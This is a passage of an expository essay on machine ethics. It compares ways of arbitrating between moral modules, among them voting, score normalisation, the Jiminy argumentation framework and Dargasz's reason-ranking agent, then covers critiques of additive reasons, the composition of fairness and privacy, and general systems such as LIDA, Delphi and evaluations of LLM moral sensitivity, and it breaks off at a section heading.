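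The robot wouldn't switch if the designers fixed the scale once, over every choice an agent could face. However, some theories have no best possible outcome. A utilitarian, for example, can always imagine one more happy person. Another proposal is to equalise the variance of the scores, which measures their typical distance from the average and depends less on the two extremes. The robot still switches to Y if the variance is measured over X, Y and Z alone, and measuring it over all possible options requires deciding how much each option counts towards the average.

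A more basic objection is that any normalisation assumes the theories have the same amount at stake, but one of them may imply that hardly anything matters very much. Without normalisation, however, a theory with a credence of 0.001 can override all the others if its scores run into the millions.

Many theories don't produce scores. The Kantian module in the train example returns only that diverting the train is wrong. An agent could avoid scores by following whichever theory has the highest credence, but it would then ignore B, despite its credence of 0.4, even where A rates the options almost equally. And if someone divides A into two variants with credences of 0.3 each, B then has the highest credence and the agent does Y, although both variants of A recommend X.

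Modules for single values face a similar problem. Alcaraz and others developed a system called AJAR, in which several judges supervise a learning agent, one for each moral value. A judge collects the arguments that survive scrutiny for and against what the agent just did. One way for it to compute a score is

pros / (pros + cons)

with ½ if there are none. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so no judge can dominate by using bigger numbers. But one weak argument in favour, with none against, scores the same as ten strong ones. AJAR then combines the scores with the reward for the agent's task, and Alcaraz admits that the way it does so is somewhat arbitrary.

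### Letting the modules argue

Voting and adding up scores both start from finished verdicts. Alcaraz objects to voting because a stakeholder with a very relevant argument cannot share it, even if it would have changed the others' positions. Adding up scores has the same problem.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2022), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, develop the idea of a moral council into a design in which the modules exchange arguments. Each stakeholder has an avatar inside the machine, which contains norms that the stakeholder supplied in advance. Some norms classify things (a certain smell counts as evidence of cannabis), some impose duties, and others grant exceptions. If all the stakeholders recommend the same action, Jiminy recommends it too. Otherwise it goes through three steps:

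1. It builds the arguments that follow from each avatar's norms and works out which of them attack which. This may already resolve the dilemma.
2. If not, it pools the norms of all the avatars, which can produce arguments that no single avatar could have made.
3. If the dilemma remains, rules that depend on the context determine which stakeholder takes precedence.

An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. Suppose Annie, her daughter and her doctor each have an avatar. Annie's avatar argues that the robot should stay silent because she asked it to. Her daughter's avatar argues that the robot should send a message because a missed dose is dangerous. These two arguments attack each other, and so far neither wins. The doctor's avatar then adds that taking this drug a day late does no harm. Nothing attacks that argument, and it defeats the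 daughter's, which was the only one attacking Annie's. Annie's argument therefore stands, and the robot stays silent without anyone having to decide whether she matters more than her daughter.

Pooling can help in other cases. Suppose the doctor's norms classify a patient with a high fever as unable to decide about treatment, and the law requires carers to inform such a patient's family. Neither the doctor's norms nor the law alone gives the robot a reason to inform the family, but together they do.

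Of these methods, Jiminy probably makes the best use of the information in the modules. It can also explain its recommendation by listing the arguments that won and the ones they defeated. But the stakeholders have to supply their norms beforehand, since they can't be on call whenever the robot needs a decision. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits Jiminy to situations the stakeholders predicted. People most want a general agent for the situations nobody predicted. Liao and colleagues reply that legislators can't predict everything either, and amend the law when a new danger appears.

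Stakeholders may also have reasons to withhold information. Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, which other stakeholders could use against it. The manufacturer may therefore disclose as little as possible. Alcaraz also thinks it is unrealistic to work out in advance which actions are legitimate when their effects are uncertain, and so uses a modified Jiminy to judge a learning agent's actions after it has taken them.

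Pooling arguments also doesn't always settle a conflict. Annie's argument and her daughter's would have remained deadlocked without the doctor's information, and two conclusions can be equally well supported even after pooling. Jiminy then has to rank the stakeholders. Using a ranking only for what the arguments couldn't settle is a real improvement on starting with one, but those cases are the hardest.

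### Ranking reasons

Dargasz's agent also uses a ranking, but it ranks reasons instead of stakeholders and learns the ranking from feedback. Its logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. Each reason is a default rule, which links a fact to an obligation that other reasons can override. In the bridge scenario, one rule links a person on the bridge to an obligation not to push anyone off, and another links a person in the water to an obligation to rescue them.

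At every step, the agent identifies the morally relevant facts and the obligations they trigger. If no single action satisfies all of these obligations, the higher-ranked rule defeats the lower. If the agent has no ranking for the conflict, it picks at random between the sets of rules it could consistently follow, so that it can still act. When the remaining obligations include a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes control. When they are only constraints, a filter removes the actions that would probably violate them, and the delivery network chooses from the rest.

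A moral judge watches the agent and can object to what it does. When the judge objects, it gives the obligation the agent should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it just acted on. An agent that starts with no moral rules can therefore acquire them case by case.

Dargasz tested this in a simulated world of seven by seven squares. The agent has to carry a package across a bridge that another person is also using, while a second person walks along the shore and may fall into the water. Dargasz trained the networks for delivery, rescue and bridge safety separately, then gave the agent 100 episodes of feedback from a simple program that acted as a judge. The feedback taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge. Dargasz considers this ranking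 defensible, assuming the judge doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent that adds everything up. It had one network and one reward, which combined delivery, rescues and pushes, with a weight on the moral part large enough that the best policy would never sacrifice it for a delivery. Each agent then went through 1,000 test episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Weighted-sum agent |
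|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent did what the judge had taught it. It detected a conflict between its two obligations in 44 episodes and pushed someone in 44 episodes. It also rescued everyone who needed rescuing. Its number of rescues was lower mostly because it often delivered its package, which ended the episode, before the second person fell in.

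Still, the weighted-sum agent got better results. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time, so the 44 pushes were unnecessary. It had also learned where the second person would fall in, and went there to wait.

That knowledge was specific to one small world. In a version with two bridges, Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, and both agents did badly. The reason-based agent made 99 rescues over 396 episodes with someone in the water, and the weighted-sum agent made 61 over 791. To repair the reason-based agent, Dargasz only had to retrain its rescue network, while the weighted-sum agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. Retraining one module isn't always enough, though. In another test, Dargasz moved a person who was blocking one bridge to the other. The reason-based agent pushed people off 438 times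 in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict, because its bridge-safety network hadn't learned that the second bridge was dangerous. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then delivered only 586 packages because its delivery network kept directing it to the blocked route, so that network needed retraining too.

The ranking ignores probabilities, and retraining can't fix this. In a version with chance events, Dargasz started the agent next to a person on the bridge with someone else already in the water. Colliding with the person on the bridge had a 50% chance of pushing them in. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of going under at each step, the agent pushed someone 456 times in 1,000 episodes and completed 761 rescues. When that chance was 30%, it pushed someone 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. A human rescuer would at some point question whether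 running across the bridge was worth it, but the agent can't, because its rule refers only to the fact that someone is in the water.

Dargasz sees an advantage in this as well. An agent that maximises a reward may suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, even though nobody chose that threshold and it has no moral significance. This is a fair objection to hidden thresholds, but it doesn't show that there should be no threshold. Dargasz accepts that a judge should be able to make probabilities count, and that the current agent has no straightforward way to do this.

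GRACE, the architecture by Jahn and colleagues, likewise keeps its moral reasoning in a separate component.

### When later rules override earlier ones

Rankings like these don't depend on when the agent learned each rule, but in a simulation by Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, new rules can override old ones. *Exploiting Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* (Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2013) summarises the story, in which a robot has to rescue a princess whom a wizard has imprisoned in a castle. A river blocks the way, and a different minion of the wizard guards each of its two bridges, so the robot must defeat a guard to cross.

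The robot reasons backwards from its goal and finds three scenarios: crossing the first bridge, crossing the second, or crossing neither and giving up the rescue. It then reasons forwards to the consequences of each and uses its moral rules and preferences to choose. As the story runs, the princess can impose new rules, which may conflict with the old ones or with the robot's own survival. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira explains that new rules add to the earlier ones and sometimes replace them when the two contradict each other. The robot ends up with a mixture of moral approaches, as Pereira thinks people do, since nobody follows only the morals of a knight errant, or only those of Kant or Gandhi.

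Suppose the princess first forbids the robot to harm anyone and later orders it to rescue her whatever it takes. If later rules take priority, the robot fights a guard. If she gives the orders in reverse, it stays on its side of the river. Courts similarly let later statutes override earlier ones, but those statutes come from a legislature with the authority to change the law. A newer rule isn't necessarily right, and the latest person to instruct a care robot might have no authority over it, as with a burglar. Pereira's simulation usefully shows that a machine's morality can change while it is running, but a real agent would also need a rule about who may change it.

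The programming language that Saptawijaya and Pereira developed for such updates also has a technical limit. The programmer must know all the rules at the start, because each rule needs a name that lets the program switch it on or off.

### Who arbitrates the arbitration rule?

Designers have to choose among these methods, because none of the modules can. In the vote about Annie, the robot stays silent if the modules vote on the action and alerts her family if they vote on the conditions, so the choice of procedure decides whether her secret is kept. The designers can't defend that choice by pointing to the health module or the privacy module, because the procedure is meant to resolve conflicts between the two. An arbitration rule that works in every domain is already a general moral judgment. Modules can therefore seem only to postpone the problem, since the designers would first need the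 general competence that the modules were supposed to provide.

The natural reply is that an arbitration rule can be much less than a complete moral theory. It can be limited to the conflicts that come up. Dargasz's agent, for example, learns one ranking from one objection. The rule can also be explicit. A doctor who reads that the robot ranks any risk to health above any promise can object to that ranking more easily than to a weight of 3.45 inside a reward function. And people can revise the rule when they find a mistake.

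This argument is persuasive for a robot with a limited job and attentive supervisors, but less so for a general agent, because a modest rule leaves many conflicts unresolved. Dargasz's agent settles them at random, and Jiminy can end in a tie.

Dargasz's algorithm, as written, adds rankings but never removes any, so it can't properly revise a judgment. If a judge first ranked rescuing above not pushing and later changed their mind, the agent would rank each rule above the other. This is presumably easy to fix, but the fix requires another rule about which judgment should prevail. Dargasz also acknowledges not knowing who the judge should be. Relying on public opinion would make the agent's ethics depend on what is popular, and relying on one group would impose its convictions on everyone else. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent with a few reasons that many moral theories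 support, so that the judge would be correcting a set of reasons that is already reasonable.

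## Do correct narrow judgments add up to a correct overall judgment?

A robot that combines moral modules can make wrong decisions even when every module passes its own tests. Voting, weighting and ranking all start from judgments that the modules have already made, so an engineer may expect correct judgments and a sensible arbitration rule to produce a correct decision. But testing the health module on health questions and the privacy module on privacy questions doesn't show that the joined system will decide correctly.

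The simplest version of this expectation is the additive model of reasons, which Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, sets out formally. Let *x* be 1 if a morally relevant factor is present and −1 if it is absent. The factor's weight *w* is positive if its presence counts for an act and negative if its presence counts against it. With *n* factors, one ought to do the act if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > 0

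The model assumes that the factors' contributions add up, and that each factor has the same weight whatever else is true of the case. Kagan (1988) argues against the first assumption in *The additive fallacy*, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues against the second.

### The additive fallacy

In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by as he dies. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels inferred that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

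Kagan called this a contrast argument. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) explains the charge that such arguments covertly assume additivity. If killing always added the same amount of wrongness, one well-chosen pair of cases could measure it. But if factors combine in some other way, killing could add nothing in one pair of cases and a great deal in another.

For example, suppose malice alone gives an act a wrongness of 10, killing alone also gives it 10, and the two together still give it 10. Both of Rachels's men act from malice, so killing makes no difference to how wrong their acts are. A doctor who acts out of mercy has no malice, so killing raises the wrongness from 0 to 10. This rule may well be false, but we can't show that from the story of the cousins.

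Engineers test modules in much the same way, by changing one feature, keeping the rest fixed and seeing whether the output changes. If they tested a module only on cases involving malicious people, it could correctly treat killing and letting die alike in every test and still be wrong about the doctor.

For some combinations, no choice of weights works. In one of Keeling's cases, a bomb explodes if exactly one of two switches changes position. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. When only the first gets through, *w*₁ − *w*₂ must be positive, and when only the second does, *w*₂ − *w*₁ must be positive. These two numbers add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. Treating a total of zero as a reason to panic doesn't help, because the totals for both villains getting through and for neither,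 *w*₁ + *w*₂ and −*w*₁ − *w*₂, would then both have to be negative, and they also add up to zero.

Defenders of the additive model can reply that the case lists the wrong factors. Our reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, which is a single factor. Keeling accepts this reply as reasonable and offers a harder problem, which we can adapt to Annie. Suppose the robot should message her family only if the risk is serious *and* she lacks the capacity to decide, but should ask her again if *at least one* of these is true. If the two factors have equal weight and only one is present, the total is zero. If the rule treats zero as a yes, the robot will wrongly message her family, and if it treats zero as a no, the robot will wrongly fail to ask her again. Keeling proves that unequal weights don't solve the problem.

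The designers can give each action its own threshold, which is easy to program. Keeling objects that what one ought to do would then depend on the threshold as well as the weights of the reasons. In a modular robot, the health and autonomy modules could both be right about Annie and still not provide enough information for the decision. The arbitration rule has to include the requirement that one action needs both findings.

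### Features that change sides

MedEthEx partly escapes this problem because it checks each difference between scores against a minimum instead of adding the differences up. But since all its conditions are minimums, a better score on a duty can never count against an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy denies that moral features are this consistent. He defends the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third.

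Dancy's clearest example concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that swaps red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It is no longer any reason, even an outweighed one, to believe that the thing is red. Dancy thinks reasons for action work in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you are protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

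Holism is the main argument for particularism, which in its boldest form rejects moral principles altogether. Dancy thinks a more cautious form is more defensible. On this view, there may be some moral principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them, and a perfect moral judge would need much more than principles and the skill to apply them.

Holists have names for the ways context matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever illustrate them using the example of a funny remark. An appreciative audience *enables* the humour to be a reason for making the remark. A gloomy mood that needs breaking *intensifies* that reason. If the remark would offend someone, that may *defeat* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all.

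Annie's request for secrecy can lose its force in a similar way. Suppose she made it because a neighbour who is after her money told her to. The request then gives the robot little or no reason to stay silent, and the neighbour's part in it may be a reason to tell someone. The privacy module detects only that the person entitled to request secrecy has done so, and it returns a reason for silence, as it rightly does in almost every other case. The autonomy module checks for outside pressure, so the privacy module needs that module's finding to determine correctly whether the request is a reason for silence.

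Dancy objects to defining a feature's contribution as the difference it would make if nothing else mattered. He compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

### Can stable reasons be found underneath?

Ross, whose duties the Andersons used, held that a basic duty always counts the same way, although other duties can outweigh it. He could accept most of Dancy's examples because he distinguished basic duties from derived ones. In Dancy's illustration, a father may have a duty to go to London today to see his son, but only because he promised to. The fact that his son expects him is a reason to go on some days and not on others, while the duty to keep promises doesn't change.

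This works quite well for Annie. Her request would be a derived reason, resting on a basic duty to respect her own choices, and a request that her neighbour forced on her isn't really her choice. Dancy replies with counterexamples to the basic duties themselves. Someone might promise not to keep their next three promises, and it is unclear whether this gives them any reason to break those promises. Roger Crisp has proposed the virtues as the stable core instead, so that generosity or honesty always counts in an act's favour. Dancy answers that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it.

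Another reply is that what holists call reasons, enablers and defeaters are parts of one larger "whole" reason. Brad Hooker (not the Hooker who criticised GenEth), Crisp, Joseph Raz and Jonathan Bennett have each proposed this. The whole reason for keeping quiet would then include that Annie asked, that nobody pressured her and that silence endangers nobody else. This whole reason could count the same way wherever it occurs.

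Dancy objects that the absence of pressure only allows the request to be a reason to keep quiet, and isn't itself a reason. The distinction is sensible, but it matters little to an engineer, because the robot has to check for pressure either way. A more practical worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Price, is that such large sets of facts may seldom recur. This matters for a machine that learns from cases, because it needs reasons that recur.

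Holism doesn't rule out principles. Ridge and McKeever point out that Kant arguably treated happiness as a reason that varies with context, since it counts in an act's favour only when morality permits the means of obtaining it. That variation follows a simple rule that a programmer could write down. Dancy responds that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2002) defends a middle position, on which some considerations change direction with context and others never do.

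The boldest form of particularism would be a problem for any moral machine, modular or not. Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to the view that no finite rule takes us from the reasons in a case to the right verdict. Every program is a finite rule, so if that view is right, no program could give the right verdict in every possible case. Berker thinks the view undermines itself, because it leaves no clear sense in which a reason "counts in favour" of anything.

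An engineer doesn't need to settle whether moral principles exist, because even if they do, a module may need facts from outside its scope to apply them. Its designers may not know in advance which facts those are.

### Writing the interactions in

An engineer could respond by treating each interaction as another feature. In the bomb case, we can add a third term, *x*₁*x*₂, which is −1 when exactly one villain gets through and 1 otherwise. If we give this term a weight of −1 and the other two weights of zero, the total is positive exactly when we ought to panic. Likewise, the designers could add a feature for "Annie asked for secrecy under pressure" and give it a weight that cancels the weight of her request.

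In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the related philosophical view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. Brown proves that such a sum is always possible in one sense: for a finite set of possibilities, any values we give to complete situations can be rewritten as sums of the values of their parts.

One of his examples is a view he attributes to Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. The parts in Brown's proof are odd ones. Each is the fact that some complete situation *doesn't* hold. If the four situations have the values in the first column, his method gives their parts the values in the second:

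| Situation | Value of the situation | Value of its not holding |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

A virtuous, happy person isn't in any of the other three situations, so the value is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, as it should be. The other rows work the same way. But we had to know all four totals before we could calculate the parts, and there are as many parts as situations. Brown accepts that this may look like cheating to someone who thinks the parts should explain the whole, but replies that he is asking only whether the sums can match. A designer who wants modules to work out the verdict on a new case does need the parts to explain the whole.

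Adding interaction terms one at a time is more useful, since most of them may turn out to be zero. Still, the number of possible terms grows quickly:

| Yes-or-no features | Pairs | Triples | All terms, including single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 127 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |

Somebody has to supply the moral judgments, in addition to the computing time this may take. To find the weight of a triple, a designer needs verdicts on cases where all three features vary, and experts may never have considered such cases. A learning program can work with fewer verdicts if its designer assumes that most interactions are zero, but Kagan and Dancy question that assumption. The new terms also don't belong to any one module. A term for pressure and secrecy together involves both autonomy and privacy, so a team that tests only one of these modules will miss it.

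### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Computer science has a close parallel to this problem, with exact definitions and proofs. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies systems built from classifiers, which here are programs that decide who gets something, such as an advert or a college place. The paper assumes that for each task we can measure how different any two people are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is *individually fair* if the gap between any two people's chances of a positive outcome is never larger than the difference between them for that task. For example, people who are equally qualified for a job must have equal chances of seeing its advert.

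Dwork and Ilvento proved that fairness can disappear when two tasks compete for the same person. Take any two tasks whose measures of difference aren't all-or-nothing. There are always classifiers for them that are fair separately but unfair together, whatever rule decides who wins when both want the same person. (It doesn't follow that every pair of fair classifiers fails.)

Their running example is a web page with space for one advert. Let us say that Maria and Tom are equally qualified for a job, and that Maria, who has just had a baby, is much likelier to buy household goods. Their difference for household goods is 0.5, so the household advertiser may fairly bid for Maria 60% of the time and for Tom 10% of the time. The job advertiser bids for each of them 50% of the time. If the bids are independent and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, their chances of seeing the job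 advert are:

- Maria: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 20%
- Tom: (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 45%

The gap should have been zero, yet neither advertiser has done anything unfair by its own standard, and the job advertiser may not know that Maria has a child. Similarly, a care robot can do only one thing at a time. If it always handles medical alerts before chatting, then of two equally lonely residents, the one with more alerts will get less conversation.

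It can also be unclear which standard the whole system should meet. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay for themselves, five need help with a quarter of the fees, and three need help with all of them. The financial aid office gives everyone the same chance of a full award, which seems fair. But the two who can pay will attend with or without the award, while the poorest three can attend only if they win it. Whether this is unfair depends on how we should compare students when the outcome is attendance, and the measures that the admissions and financial aid offices use to compare students may not settle that.

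Composition succeeds under some conditions. If each classifier can decide independently, without taking anything away from the others, each task stays fair. If the tasks must compete, the system can first pick a task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and run only that task's classifier. With even odds, Maria and Tom would each have a 25% chance of seeing the job advert, but the system would show fewer adverts overall. Moral modules would have a more serious drawback, because a robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to consider Annie's health or her privacy would often ignore the one that mattered more.

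Fair decisions can combine into an unfair result when people need only one success, as when students apply to several colleges. If two colleges each admit one student with a probability of 0.5 and another with a probability of 0.01, the students' chances of at least one place are 0.75 and about 0.02. The gap has grown from 0.49 to about 0.73, which is unfair if 0.49 was the largest gap allowed. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can't happen when a college is added to an existing system if both are fair and both give every student a chance of at least one half.

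The parallel with ethics isn't perfect, because there is no agreed measure of how morally different two cases are, but the lesson for testing still applies. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components can't safely establish whether a system is fair, because components that look unfair may also make a fair system when combined carefully.

### Two acceptable disclosures

A similar problem could arise for Annie even if every module is about privacy. Suppose her robot has one module for shopping and another for appointments. Each may tell people what they need to know, unless this would raise their estimate of the chance that Annie is ill above 50%. A neighbour who helps her starts with an estimate of 5%. The shopping module asks him to stop bringing grapefruit, which interferes with some medicines. The appointments module tells him that she is out every Thursday morning. Either disclosure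 alone would raise his estimate to 20%, so each module allows its own disclosure.

To combine them, we can convert the probabilities to odds, which are the chance that Annie is ill divided by the chance that she isn't. The neighbour's odds start at 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.0526. An estimate of 20% means odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so each disclosure multiplies the odds by 0.25 / 0.0526, or about 4.75. This multiplier, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the evidence is if Annie is ill than if she isn't.

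If the disclosures are independent evidence, the second multiplies the odds by 4.75 again:

0.25 × 4.75 = 1.1875

1.1875 / (1 + 1.1875) ≈ 54%

The neighbour now thinks that Annie is probably ill, and the robot has broken its limit although neither module broke its own. A third disclosure of the same strength would raise his estimate to about 85%. If he had learned nothing new from the second disclosure, his estimate would have stayed at 20%. The result therefore depends on how the two pieces of evidence are related, which neither module can work out alone.

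A shared budget would prevent this. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so the modules together may multiply them by at most 19. The grapefruit request multiplies them by 4.75, which leaves a factor of 4, so the robot must withhold or blur the message about Thursdays. The designers could also divide the budget beforehand, so that the modules wouldn't need to communicate. With two independent disclosures, each module could have a limit of about 18.7% instead of 50%.

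Computer scientists already do something like this with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Each release has a maximum privacy loss, and Dwork and Ilvento note that the total loss is at most the sum of these maximums, even if nobody coordinates the releases. A simple record of likelihood ratios gives a weaker guarantee, because two facts can each reveal almost nothing and yet identify an illness together. A robot that keeps such a record therefore has to measure each disclosure against what the neighbour already knows.

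### When modules can work apart

Designers can safely separate modules whose concerns seldom interact. When Annie takes her pill and how fast the robot drives her to the shops will rarely affect each other, so different teams can build and test the modules that decide them. But testing each module alone provides no evidence that interactions are rare. To get that evidence, designers have to test the modules together on cases chosen because they raise several concerns at once.

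Separation can also be safe when interactions are common but known. Many drugs are dangerous in combination, but pharmacists can dispense them safely by checking each prescription against a list of known interactions. The designers of Annie's robot could similarly require the privacy module to give a request no weight until the autonomy module has checked whether it was made under pressure.

A shared budget suits harms that add up on a common scale, such as disclosures to one person or interruptions to someone's sleep. Each module then needs as input only the amount of budget left, not the other modules' reasons for using it. However, a budget wouldn't have helped with the neighbour who pressured Annie, because pressure changes whether her request counts.

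A robot with a narrow job can plausibly meet these conditions, since its designers can go through the combinations it is likely to face. The designers of a general agent can't list the interactions in situations nobody foresaw, and can only guess that there will be few. A budget is more robust, because a cap on what the neighbour may learn about Annie can still apply when a module has an unforeseen reason to tell him more.

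## Can one general system learn morality without modules?

A single general system has no moral modules, so its designers don't have to list how modules interact. If the system uses the same abilities to consider everything about Annie's refusal at once, nobody has to specify beforehand that pressure from a neighbour undermines her request for secrecy. People seem to work in roughly this way. The research Stenseke reports suggests that they have no separate moral faculty, so they presumably judge moral questions with the memory, attention and reasoning they use for everything else.

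### LIDA and ordinary cognition

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) worked out this idea for LIDA, a computer model of human cognition as a whole. LIDA builds on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in the brain at once and compete for attention, and the brain broadcasts the winner's content to all the others.

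LIDA repeats a short cycle, five to ten times a second. Suppose a robot that runs on LIDA has just offered Annie her pill:

1. Detectors pick up simple features of what the robot senses, and perceptual memory turns them into things it can recognise, such as Annie, the pill and a shake of the head.
2. These cue memories, such as her refusal last week. Small programs called codelets combine the perceptions and memories into a model of the current situation.
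3. Other codelets each put forward one part of that model for attention. One might put forward the untaken pill, and another Annie's distress.
4. The part with the most activation wins, and LIDA broadcasts it to the whole system.
5. The broadcast activates stored templates for actions that suit the situation. LIDA selects one action and carries it out.

No step in this cycle is specifically moral. Values enter through feelings, which LIDA represents as positive or negative quantities linked to people, objects and actions. A strong feeling about Annie's distress makes the robot more likely to attend to it and to select an action to relieve it.

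Harder decisions take many cycles. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who is tempted to copy the company's Photoshop software onto a home computer. One codelet proposes copying it, which starts a timer. The proposal cues the memory of a rule against stealing, and a second codelet uses the rule to object, which stops and resets the timer. A third supports the proposal on the grounds that most of the work would be for the company, which restarts the timer. If the timer runs out before another objection, LIDA acts on the proposal. To prevent endless debate, each restart allows a little less time, and proposals and objections lose strength each time they win attention.

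This is an odd arbitration rule, because a good objection can lose simply by having come up several times already. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure may force a decision before LIDA has dealt with every objection. They want a practical agent that considers as much ethically relevant information as it can in the time available, and people often decide similarly.

They also describe LIDA as "morally neutral", since it could act on a strong impulse without considering anyone else's needs. To deliberate morally, it would need codelets that respond to morally relevant information, such as the expressions on people's faces. They leave open whether these codelets would need a special design. If so, LIDA would have moral modules after all. It already has modules for memory, attention and action selection, but no separate one for morality.

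The LIDA proposal shows how a general system could include moral considerations, but it provides no evidence that such a system would judge well, because only parts of LIDA were running in 2010. Later work on similar models of cognition has provided little such evidence. Hajdas's bachelor's thesis, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (2025), reviewed nine working systems. No two used the same architecture, and none used a standard benchmark. In one, the agent's only decision was which of two coloured keys to fetch.

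### Delphi

Hajdas left out systems that use neural networks, where most of the progress has been. An early example was Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington presented in October 2021. A user could type in any action and get a moral verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) gives the example of beating up an ocelot for toys, which Delphi classed as wrong even though probably nobody had asked about it before.

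Delphi's designers gave it no moral theory and no modules for particular domains. They trained it on millions of moral judgments by Americans from five datasets. Human raters agreed with 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training. The researchers concluded that scale alone doesn't give a language model human values.

Delphi's failures were easy to find. It returned "It's okay" for telling a Christian that God does not exist, but "It is wrong" for telling a Muslim the same thing. For a faecal transplant, an effective medical treatment, it returned "It's disgusting". Many people would say the same, but that answer doesn't help a patient decide whether to have one. The researchers acknowledged that the data mainly reflected English-speaking culture in the United States, and warned against using Delphi for advice.

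A deeper problem is that the 92.1% measures agreement with people. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares systems like Delphi with a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a program would reproduce people's common mistakes, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it could do mathematics.

### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues therefore tested moral reasoning in separate steps. They gave six language models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) 12 moral cases from published research. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify any missing information. Members of the public answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. These judges rated no model significantly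 below the public on any of the five tasks, and rated four of the six models higher than the public at picking out relevant features.

But published cases make the relevant features easier to pick out, because they leave out irrelevant detail and use words like "steal" that signal what is at stake. For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases without such words and with irrelevant details added. This time the judges rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 significantly below the public at picking out relevant features. The other three models did about as well as the public.

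Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, though its size is modest. Their statistical method gives each model a coefficient β, from which we can calculate the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one:

1 / (1 + e^−β)

Claude's coefficient fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance fell from about 53% to about 41%. The human answers also weren't typical, because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each case. The judges rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Philosophers may have no advantage at this task, or the judges may have been unable to recognise one.

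Several of the same researchers have since become more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated earlier conversation. A morally sensitive model should list much the same features either way.

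The researchers compared the lists using a program that turns text into vectors and scores how similar they are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Despite the distractions, the models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

This is real progress, but a list can pass the test and still lose the feature that matters most. Suppose a model lists ten features of Annie's case, and a distraction makes it drop her request for secrecy. The method matches each feature on the first list with the closest one on the second and averages the scores. If nine features match at 0.9 and the missing one gets 0.6 from its nearest substitute, the average is

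(9 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.87

which is higher than any model's average in the study. Distractions did in fact change the number of features listed in most of the comparisons. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change of format, with the same content divided up differently, but they can't rule out that some moral content changed too. They also point out that a model with one generic answer for every case would get a perfect score.

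### Weighing it up

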